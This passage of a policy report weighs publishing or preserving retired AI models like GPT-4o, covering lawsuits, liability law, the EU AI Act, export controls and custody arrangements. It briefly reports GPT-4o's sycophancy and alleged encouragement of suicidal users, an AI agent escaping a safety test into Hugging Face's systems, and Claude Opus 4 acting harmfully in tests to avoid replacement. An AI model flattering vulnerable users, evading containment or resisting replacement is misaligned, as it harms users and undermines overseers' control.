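- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The public has already used a retired model for years, so its developer would learn less from another period of API-only access. Giving auditors the weights before everyone else would still be useful.

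Current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 (quoted in Zhang). Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may miss some dangerous abilities. These are good reasons to leave a wide margin between the retired model and the best open ones.

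The developer of a retired model has evidence about misuse that nobody has for a new one. OpenAI ran GPT-4o for millions of people and presumably kept records of the accounts it closed and the requests its filters blocked. It could use those records to work out which kinds of misuse people attempted, and which of those it prevented only with safeguards that wouldn't come with the weights.

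## Who would answer for harm done by a released model?

A released model could also hurt people who never meant to misuse it. Several families blame GPT-4o for a relative's death, and OpenAI has since added protections that would not come with the weights. If another company hosted the model and a customer were harmed, the family would probably sue the host first and might well sue OpenAI too, especially if the host had little money.

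### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links it to human ratings, because a model can learn to produce answers that look good to raters without being better.

OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users to shape its models. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company gave too much weight to this kind of short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, and too little to how people's use changes over time. It withdrew the update within days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company then concluded it should test for personality faults as it would for any other safety risk.

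The withdrawal dealt with one bad version, but the families' complaints are not limited to it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents were among the first to sue, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that version was released. ChatGPT was probably using the March 2025 version at the time, which is the one the opensource4o coalition wants OpenAI to publish.

### What the lawsuits allege

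Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it designed a defective product, failed to warn them of known dangers, and gave suicide instructions to a minor. By the end of January 2026, OpenAI faced nearly a dozen suits over GPT-4o, according to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that the model drew trusting users into delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety.

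Complaints from November 2025 allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). If a court accepted this, OpenAI would find it harder to justify publishing the weights by citing its 2024 safety ratings.

The family of Austin Gordon, who was 40, alleges that he had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, he told the chatbot he was relieved, and it replied that it had "felt the break" too. He later died by suicide. A host that relaunched the model would be offering it to many people who had also grown attached to it and lost it.

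OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms forbid users from seeking advice about self-harm. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The full logs are sealed, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

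The number of cases is still growing. In June 2026, IBTimes UK counted at least 18 in a coordinated California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI that month. In July, Carroll (2026) reported another lawsuit, from a man with bipolar disorder, in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more in October and expected them to join the California proceeding. No case seems to have reached a verdict yet.

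One case also involves harm to someone who wasn't using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his belief that she was spying on him. The two estates sued separately. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's estate's case in favour of the mother's, because whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling let both cases continue without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault.

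Some of the harm may be hard to trace to one set of weights. The mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, says her daughter told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts about 41 times, starting in January 2024. OpenAI didn't launch GPT-4o until May 2024, so an earlier model may have produced some of the replies.

### People who say it helped them

Other users credit GPT-4o with keeping them well. QbitAI cites a Forbes report that some autistic users relied on it to sort out their emotions and put their thoughts into words. At the February vigil in San Francisco, supporters pinned up messages from people who said the model had helped them in daily life.

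Both kinds of account could be true, because the same warm, agreeable manner might comfort one person and confirm another's delusions. But the accounts can't be used to estimate how often either happens, since people who felt helped had a reason to write to the campaign and bereaved families had a reason to find a lawyer.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a host with 1,270 subscribers, the number needed to cover the rent on one server, would have about two such customers in a typical week. The real number might be higher, since many people who want GPT-4o back used it for emotional support. Even a small host would need a plan for these conversations.

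### The protections that would stay behind

Since September 2025, ChatGPT has sent some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user chose. This switching happens outside GPT-4o's weights, as do OpenAI's filters and age estimates, so a third party hosting the weights would not receive it.

A host could build something similar. It could run a small program that checks each message for signs of crisis, pass any flagged conversations to a newer open-weight model such as gpt-oss, and display a helpline number.

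The host's customers might hate this. When OpenAI started switching models, users launched a petition telling it to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o, according to QbitAI. Many of them valued GPT-4o most in the conversations that triggered the switch. A host could attract subscribers by promising never to switch, but if a subscriber died and the family sued, their lawyers would show the jury that promise.

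OpenAI could instead train the model to handle a crisis better before releasing it, and that protection would at least be part of the weights. But the warmth that people miss and the model's tendency to agree too much may come from the same training, so making it less agreeable could also make it less warm.

### Developer, host and app maker

Up to three companies could be involved when a released model harms someone. OpenAI would publish the weights, a host would run them, and an app maker might buy access from the host and sell a companion with a name and a personality. Each company would control different things and could blame the others for the harm.

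| Company | What it controls | Likely accusation | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, warnings at release | It published a model it knew to be risky | Others chose how to run the model and whom to offer it to |
| Host | Filters, compression, monitoring | It sold access without adequate protection | The fault was in the weights |
| App maker | Personality, memory, age checks, advertising | It marketed the model to vulnerable people | It relied on the host's filters |

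A host that sold a GPT-4o chatbot directly to the public would also be the app maker. It would be the obvious company to sue, since it took the customer's money and could have seen the warning signs in the chats. Large hosts such as Fireworks mostly sell to software developers, so they could leave more of the responsibility for harm to the app makers.

OpenAI would have a better defence than it has now, because it would no longer run the service. But it could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger if it released GPT-4o's weights while these cases are pending, because many plaintiffs have already called the model defective. It would also have no way to recall the weights.

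An earlier case shows how the company behind a model can be sued. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, along with Google, which had close links to the company and its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against both proceed. One theory of Google's liability was that it had supplied a component of the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether that theory held. OpenAI would have a much looser connection to a stranger who downloaded GPT-4o's weights than Google had to Character.AI. US courts usually hold the supplier of a component responsible if the component was defective or if the supplier helped build it into the finished product, so plaintiffs would try to prove that the weights were defective.

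Neither a developer nor a host could easily blame the model. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* describes AB 316, a bill that stops developers from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and its final wording also covers companies that modify or use an AI system.

Someone who runs the model at home has no hosting company to sue. If that person were harmed, the developer would be the only company that might share the blame. It would argue that the user chose to run the model without protections and might have altered it.

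### What a licence can disclaim

Most open licences disclaim liability. Under Apache 2.0, which the coalition has requested, the developer supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and accepts no liability for damage unless the law requires it or the developer has agreed to it in writing. A host that gives its customers a warranty does so at its own risk and must protect the developer against any resulting claims.

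These terms would give OpenAI considerable protection if a host sued because the model behaved badly or lost the host customers. They would give much less protection against claims by the host's customers, who never agreed to OpenAI's licence, and even less against claims over harm to someone like Suzanne Adams, who wasn't a customer at all. The host could put a disclaimer in its own terms, but courts often refuse to let a seller disclaim responsibility for physical injury. The Raine case, in which OpenAI is relying on its terms of service, will test how far such terms can protect a chatbot company.

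A developer that licensed the model to a single host could go further and demand an indemnity, a promise that the host will pay if somebody sues the developer. A small host's promise is worth only as much as its assets and insurance. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a template bill that would void such indemnities when a frontier developer forces them on others. The bill would also ban liability waivers and make developers liable without proof of negligence.

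### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates whoever places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

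To qualify for the relief, the licence has to allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer can't charge for the model. Apache 2.0 could qualify, but the non-commercial licence that *Save GPT-4o* asks for would not, nor would a deal in which OpenAI sold the commercial rights to one host. The relief would save OpenAI little work, though, because it already has to do the same paperwork for its newer models.

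Models with systemic risk get no relief. These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's figure, but outside estimates for its predecessor, GPT-4, are about twice the threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, which OpenAI would struggle to do for copies it can't monitor.

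However, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not match the most advanced ones, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. OpenAI would have an excellent argument for GPT-4o, since many open-weight models now far outperform it. The argument might be harder to make for a model that was retired after only a year.

#### Would publication count as a new launch?

Releasing GPT-4o's weights probably wouldn't count as placing a new model on the EU market. The European Commission defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, whether through an API, a download or an app, and GPT-4o has been available there since 2024. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat a developer's later training of a model as part of the same model's life, so the March 2025 version should not count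 as new either. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The answer affects when developers must comply. They have had to comply at once for models launched since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They have until 2 August 2027 for older models. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general text versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, more than six months before that deadline. If it keeps the weights private, it may never have to comply fully for this model. If it publishes them, the model will presumably still be on the market at the deadline, and OpenAI will have to publish a summary of the training data, which would interest copyright owners.

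#### What the host would have to do

A host would not take over OpenAI's duties just by running the model. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. If GPT-4o's training passed the 10²⁵ threshold, a server with eight H100s would need over 30 years to do a third of that computing, so no small host will exceed the limit by fine-tuning.

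But a host that builds a chatbot on the model is the provider of an AI system, so it must tell people they are talking to a machine and mark generated content as artificial. A July 2026 amendment gave companies more time to comply with rules on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment also delayed the marking rule, but only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A new GPT-4o service would therefore have to mark its content from the start.

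The amendment gave the EU's AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems when the same developer made both the system and its underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That rule would not cover an independent host running OpenAI's model, so the host would generally answer to national authorities.

### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act provides for fines, not compensation, so the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, matters more to an injured person. It will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to put it into national law.

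The directive explicitly covers software. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which many of the American plaintiffs allege. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company can't limit or exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in a licence or a host's terms would not defeat a claim.

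The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who ran GPT-4o for friends at no charge would probably be exempt. A host charging $15 a month would not be, and could be held liable even if it had paid nothing for the weights. Making the chatbot free and using customers' personal data for advertising would not exempt the host either, because the directive counts that as commercial too.

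OpenAI's position is less certain. It could argue that it would earn nothing from an archive of old weights, but a claimant would reply that OpenAI developed GPT-4o to make money and that publishing it advertises OpenAI's other products. It is also unclear whether weights without the training data and code count as open-source software. If OpenAI were exempt from liability, a host that built the weights into a paid product could still be liable for defects in them, and might have nobody to recover the damages from.

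It is also uncertain whether the old rules would apply to OpenAI, which could argue that it placed GPT-4o on the market in 2024. But EU product law usually goes by when each item was supplied, not when the product line first appeared, and a downloadable file differs from a chat service. The host could not make this argument, because its chatbot would be a new product.

A host that altered the model could also become legally responsible as its manufacturer, because the directive applies that responsibility to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Training the model to stop refusing requests would surely count as a substantial modification, but compressing the weights might not, unless it made the model noticeably less safe.

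### Would the United States restrict open weights?

Policymakers in Washington argued over open-weight models for much of 2026. The debate intensified in July, when an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a safety test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Shivam reports that closed AI services then blocked part of the investigation because they could not distinguish the defenders from the attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

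Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 30 other companies used the incident to argue that defenders need open models, and formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share security tools. Meanwhile, lawmakers were considering limits on Chinese AI, according to Mint, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese firms that distil American models.

Restrictions on Chinese models might help the host of a retired American model by removing some of its strongest competitors. A general restriction on open weights could end the host's business, though lawmakers would have little reason to include a model from 2024. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes that companies publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security. GPT-4o might pass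 the evaluation, but releasing it would do little to advance the proposal's aim of beating Chinese models.

#### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone. Shortly before, the White House had issued an order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent rules for using it, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

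The legal basis was weak. As Tech Policy Press points out, export controls traditionally cover things that cross a border, while the weights of a hosted model stay on American servers. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the export category meant for model weights also came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

US export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, so a company hosting published weights should be fairly safe from an order like the one in June. A company hosting a model under an exclusive licence would be more exposed, because the weights would still be secret and it would be no better than Anthropic at checking its customers' nationality. The risk is remote for GPT-4o, but it would be serious for Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, if Anthropic ever considered publishing it. The government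 might well try to block the release.

### American liability bills

No federal law yet assigns liability for harm caused by an AI model, so plaintiffs rely mainly on state law. Several proposals in Congress would change that.

Two Democrats and one Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would require frontier developers to have safety plans and report incidents, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models, but that power could do little about copies people had already downloaded. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

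That wording seems to fit an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than a chatbot that harms its own user. It might cover someone in Suzanne Adams's position if a court decided that encouraging a user's delusion was an action against her. A law aimed at frontier developers would cover OpenAI but probably not a small host of an old model. The proposal could therefore make OpenAI more reluctant to publish the weights while having no direct effect on the host.

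Two Senate proposals would affect hosts more. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, and companies that deploy a system could be liable if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn has a similar rule and would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If the developer and the host both contributed to the harm, an injured person could recover the full amount from either, so OpenAI could end up paying a bankrupt host's share.

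None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). States may move faster (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have already adopted rules for frontier developers (Tam, *United States*). Those rules mostly concern large companies that train advanced models.

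A California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, matters much more to a GPT-4o host. Since January 2026, it has required operators to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law applies to anyone who offers such a chatbot to Californians, regardless of the company's size or who trained the model.

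### The host's bill for safety and insurance

Insurance may be hard to find. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording to general business policies that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. A host whose policy has this exclusion would need specialist cover, and an insurer would want to know about the lawsuits over the same model.

A host could run gpt-oss on one reserved H100 to take over sensitive conversations, which would cost about $2,400 a month at the November rental price. It might also pay $3,000 a month for insurance and $6,000 for someone to handle complaints, emergencies and paperwork, though both of these amounts are guesses. To cover all three costs, the host would need about 760 more subscribers at $15 a month, raising the total from 1,270 to about 2,030.

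A single lawsuit would be a much bigger problem. A $500,000 defense would use up well over a year's revenue from all 2,030 subscribers, even if the host won. The owners could limit their personal losses by setting up a separate company, but the service would probably close.

These costs fall mainly on careful hosts. Under a permissive licence, an anonymous host with no filters, insurance or assets could offer the same weights for less and promise never to switch models. Customers who resented OpenAI's protections might prefer that host. If one of them were harmed, the family might be unable to find the host, which would leave OpenAI as the only company they could sue.

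## Could old models stay available without publication?

A developer can keep an old model available without publishing its weights, either by running the model itself or by letting another organisation run it. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available this way. Somebody can then still correct or withdraw a faulty model, but users have to trust whoever runs it not to withdraw it without good reason.

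For most people, a hosted model is also more useful than a set of files. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible, which also takes equipment, money and skill. The paper estimates that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needs 12 H100 GPUs, costing about $300,000, to handle its longest conversations at full precision.

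| Arrangement | Who could use the model? | Who would pay? | Who could withdraw it? | What would stay secret? | What if the developer failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps running it | Subscribers or approved applicants | Developer and subscribers | Developer | Everything | Access would probably end |
| Dedicated servers at a cloud company | Customers who rent a whole server | Those customers | Developer or cloud company | Everything, except from the cloud company | It would depend on the contract |
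| Licensed host | The host's customers | The host's customers | Host, or developer under the contract | Everything, except from the host | The host might be able to continue |
| Non-profit custodian | Anyone its rules allow | Donors, developers or users | Custodian, or developer under the contract | Everything, except from the custodian | The custodian could continue |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved researchers | Developer or research grants | Developer | Nearly everything, unless researchers download the weights | Access would probably end |
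| Storage with an outside party | Nobody until release | Developer | Nobody after release | Everything until release | The outside party could release the weights or pass them on |
| Publication after a delay | Nobody until the date, then anyone | Developer until release | Nobody after release | Very little after release | The promise might lapse |

### Anthropic's promise and its one exception

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all the company's publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. From November 2025, the promise also covers models it uses heavily internally. Anthropic wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and called this a small, low-cost first step. It also promised to interview each model about its use and retirement, and to keep the answers with the weights.

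Anthropic gave the familiar reasons about users and research, and it also cited safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when the testers left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that treating retirement more carefully will make such behaviour less likely.

The promise has exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows the weights to be deleted in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. A copyright ruling could create such a requirement. The constitution also commits Anthropic to try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, but doesn't explain how.

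Preserving a model does not make it available. As Tessera and Janus put it, "can bring back" is not "will bring back". Users and researchers gain nothing from a stored model that nobody runs again.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept in its chat app for all paying subscribers. It also offered API access on request and says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it set no minimum period for keeping the model available. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and employees loved the model's character. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* questions how much of Anthropic's approach to retirement is philosophical caution and how much is marketing.

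Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, and it doesn't seem to have done so. By the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more: Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Its list of retirements shows no exceptions for these, but it also omits the one for Opus 3. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the chat app are better evidence, because they record the removal of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from the model menu on 16 January, eleven days after Opus 3 retired, and no later return of any retired model.

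Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". That could mean a hosted service, so it isn't a promise to publish weights.

A government can also interrupt a hosted model. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and customers waited 19 days to get it back. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* that reports traced the order to concerns about a South Korean partner's alleged ties to China. If so, customers around the world lost the model over a dispute they had no part in. An old, weaker model would be a much less likely target.

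### Dedicated servers at a cloud company

Amazon sells access to Claude models through its Bedrock service, and some customers pay upfront for capacity that nobody else can use. Tessera and Janus suggest offering retired models only through such reserved capacity. Amazon would store a ready-made copy of the model and its software, then start it on a server whenever a customer paid. The customer could send questions but would never receive the weights. When nobody was paying for the model, it would take up storage but no GPUs.

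This could work well for a university or a company that can afford a whole server. A group of enthusiasts could also rent one and build a chat app on it, if the contract allowed them to share access. But an individual who wanted an occasional conversation couldn't use the service on their own.

The stored copy would still need some maintenance. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* agrees that packaging a model with its software would greatly reduce the work, but warns that cloud companies have to replace their GPUs every few years and that the old package often breaks or runs very slowly on new ones. Somebody may also have to change the package to fix a security flaw. A developer could probably offer a retired model this way for several years with little effort, but not for decades.

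Amazon and Google already set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can stay available after its developer retires it, though the extra time may be short. DigitalOcean's *Model support policy* gives 25 February 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 3 on its cloud, seven weeks after Anthropic retired it. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly four months.

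### A paid licence for one or a few hosts

A developer could instead give the weights to a chosen host under a confidential contract. The host would sell access to the public, which would suit individual users much better than renting a whole server. An exclusive licence could also make a small market profitable.

The contract would specify which version the host may run, what it pays, which safeguards it must use, and how it must protect the files. It could forbid the host from training other models on the outputs. If somebody found a dangerous fault, the developer could require the host to fix it or stop running the model.

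The developer would want to know whether people were misusing the model, but customers would want their conversations kept private. Anthropic has tried a compromise with business customers of its Mythos and Fable models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, these customers can store 30 days of conversations on their own servers while Anthropic's software checks for signs of attacks. If the software finds something, it alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic can't read the conversations.

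A licensed host could accept similar checks. However, a dishonest host could keep running its own copy of the model without the checks, whereas Anthropic can cut off a customer who refuses them. The developer would need to choose a company with a reputation to lose and inspect its systems.

A licence could protect users if the developer went bankrupt, because US bankruptcy law generally lets a company with a licence for trade secrets or copyrighted material keep using it on the agreed terms. The protection would be weak if the contract let the developer end the licence at any time, and a careful host would hesitate to invest on such terms. If the host failed instead, the developer could license another one, though users might have to wait for it to set up the service.

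### A non-profit custodian

Representatives of the organisations Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have publicly offered to help form a foundation to preserve retired models, according to Tessera and Janus. The foundation would run the models, protect the developers' trade secrets and take on the legal duties. It has not yet been formed and would need money, staff and secure servers.

A foundation would have a clear advantage over a commercial host or a busy AI company because looking after little-used models would be its main job. It could also take models from several developers and let researchers compare them.

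A foundation that kept the weights would have to protect them from criminals, foreign governments and its own staff. Weights of 500 gigabytes fit on a portable drive, and one successful theft could have the same result as publication. Encryption would protect a stored copy, but the foundation would have to decrypt the weights to run the model. If it held models from several companies, it could spread the cost of security among the companies, but a single break-in might expose all the models.

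Security could easily cost more than computing. A server with eight H100s costs about $228,000 a year. If the foundation also employed three engineers and security specialists at $200,000 each, it would need $828,000 a year for one model. An endowment paying 4% a year would have to hold about $21 million to cover that. The salaries are guesses, and a foundation guarding more dangerous models would need a larger team.

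Each additional model could require renting another server. Anthropic released seven Opus models in about fifteen months, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). Keeping all seven ready to use would cost at least $1.6 million a year in rent. The foundation could save money by starting the less popular models only on request.

Developers could pay for preservation when they retire a model. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post compares this to archaeology, since most EU countries make builders of large projects pay for site surveys. No comparable rule exists for AI models, so a foundation would depend on donations, user fees or voluntary payments from developers.

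The foundation's views about AI would matter too. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, writes on behalf of Anima Labs that retiring a model is effectively an act of disrespect towards it. The lab's founders did not review the essay before publication. People with that view would probably take good care of a model, but a developer might fear that they would resist shutting it down if someone found a serious danger. The developer would probably insist on independent directors and a contract specifying who can order a shutdown.

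### Access for vetted researchers

A developer could limit access to an old model to researchers whose identity and plans have been checked. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In one, approved researchers download the weights and agree to follow security rules, much as medical researchers do with sensitive data from UK Biobank. In the other, they use the model inside a sandbox, a controlled computer system that doesn't give them the weights.

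A good sandbox would be enough for most research on retired models. Researchers could send the model thousands of questions or record its internal calculations, then take away the results. Downloads would give them more freedom, but the weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

A developer that screens applications for access might reject projects that could embarrass it, so an independent panel would be a better judge of projects that criticise the developer. When Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3, researchers who wanted API access had to submit a project outline to the company's staff, according to *Economics of Claude 3 inference*. The essay argues that informal exploration by enthusiasts has also produced useful safety research, and people who are only exploring may not have a project to describe. Anthropic later encouraged anyone who would find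 the model valuable to apply.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such programmes need continuing funding for infrastructure and monitoring. A developer could lose interest in paying for one if only a few people applied each year. The programmes also don't help people who used the model for companionship or everyday work.

### Storage with an outside party

Software companies sometimes use escrow, in which a neutral party stores a program's source code and gives it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. A developer could do the same with a retired model. It would encrypt a complete copy, deposit it with an outside party, and split the key among, for example, five trustees, any three of whom could together unlock the model. The agreement would specify when they may do so, for example if the developer closes or decides to delete its own copy, or on an agreed publication date.

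Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve its models depends on the company surviving. He proposes that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it fails and keep them until publication is safe. He thinks it is unreasonable to ask for publication now because of the trade secrets involved. Escrow could preserve the weights if Anthropic fails, without disclosing those secrets early.

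It would also be much cheaper than a working service, because the outside party would need no GPUs. A thief who stole the encrypted files could not use them without the key. The trustees could be a weakness, so they should belong to different organisations and preferably live in different countries.

An incomplete deposit might be useless, so the deposit should include everything needed to run the model, not only the weights. Before the developer shuts the model down, an auditor should run the deposited copy and check that it gives the same probabilities as the original. Even then, engineers might have to repair the code before it would run on the GPUs of 2040.

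The developer should sign the escrow agreement while it is financially healthy. Otherwise its creditors might argue that it gave away valuable property just before going bankrupt. Escrow can't protect the weights if a court orders every copy destroyed, and nobody can use the model until the trustees release it.

### A promised date or a gradual release

A developer could promise to publish a model's weights three years after retiring it, provided the model passed a safety test. The delay would probably reduce both the developer's commercial loss and the marginal risk, but most of the model's former users would have switched to other models by then.

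The developer would have little reason to keep the promise. By the promised date, the managers who made it might have left, and publication would bring legal risk and hardly any income. xAI apparently missed its own date for publishing Grok 3's weights without penalty. A developer that ran the safety test itself could also set a standard the model was sure to fail.

Escrow could make the promise more credible. Trustees would hold the weights and publish them on the agreed date unless an independent auditor found that the model had failed the test. The developer could also deposit money that it would lose if it blocked the release of a model that had passed.

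But a promise that nobody can change would be dangerous, because researchers might discover a new way to misuse the model shortly before the date. The trustees should be able to postpone publication for six months at a time, publishing their reasons each time. They could still make excuses, but this arrangement would be harder to abuse than leaving the whole decision to the developer.

Özcan and colleagues argue that the openness of a release should depend on how safe the developer can show the model to be. Under their proposal, most models could be fully open. A model above an agreed danger threshold could still go to approved researchers if it was useful to science. A developer that couldn't release a model safely in any form shouldn't release it.

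They propose this system for advanced models in general, but it would suit retired models especially well. When a developer retires a model, it could first offer access in a sandbox, later allow approved downloads, and publish the weights once open models match the retired model's most dangerous abilities. If problems appeared in the sandbox, the developer could stop the release before it became irreversible.

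The main difficulty is that developers have no common thresholds. Özcan and colleagues contrast Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic said might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, with an open-weight DeepSeek model that scored higher on general tests in July 2025. Those tests did not measure that risk, but the example shows that two companies can treat similar models very differently. If one company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, the other's caution does little to protect the public. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop shared thresholds and tests.

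### How three arrangements would work for GPT-4o

According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), OpenAI plans to retire the last general text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, the real-time voice and audio versions on 20 January, and the transcription models on 26 February. OpenAI could still arrange any of the following after those dates, as long as it keeps the weights.

OpenAI could license the March 2025 chat version of GPT-4o to one company, which would host it for text only. Suppose the host's expenses were one server, the safety and insurance costs estimated in the last section, $10,000 a month for security, and 10% of its revenue paid to OpenAI. It would need about 3,000 subscribers at $15 a month to cover these expenses, which is less than 0.4% of the roughly 800,000 people who may have been using GPT-4o daily in January 2026.

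Microsoft would be the safest host for OpenAI's secrets, because it already sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. But 3,000 subscribers would bring in only $45,000 a month, which is unlikely to interest a company of that size. A smaller host would care more about these customers, but OpenAI would have to trust it with the model's design. Using an outside host is the only one of the three arrangements that would give former users their chatbot back soon, but it would expose OpenAI and the host to lawsuits if the model harmed someone.

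OpenAI could run GPT-4o for researchers one day a week. They would submit their questions in advance, and a server with eight H100s could produce up to 173 million tokens that day. Renting the server for those days would cost about $39,000 a year at the median on-demand price. OpenAI could offer each dated version in turn, including the chat versions that programmers could never call by a fixed name.

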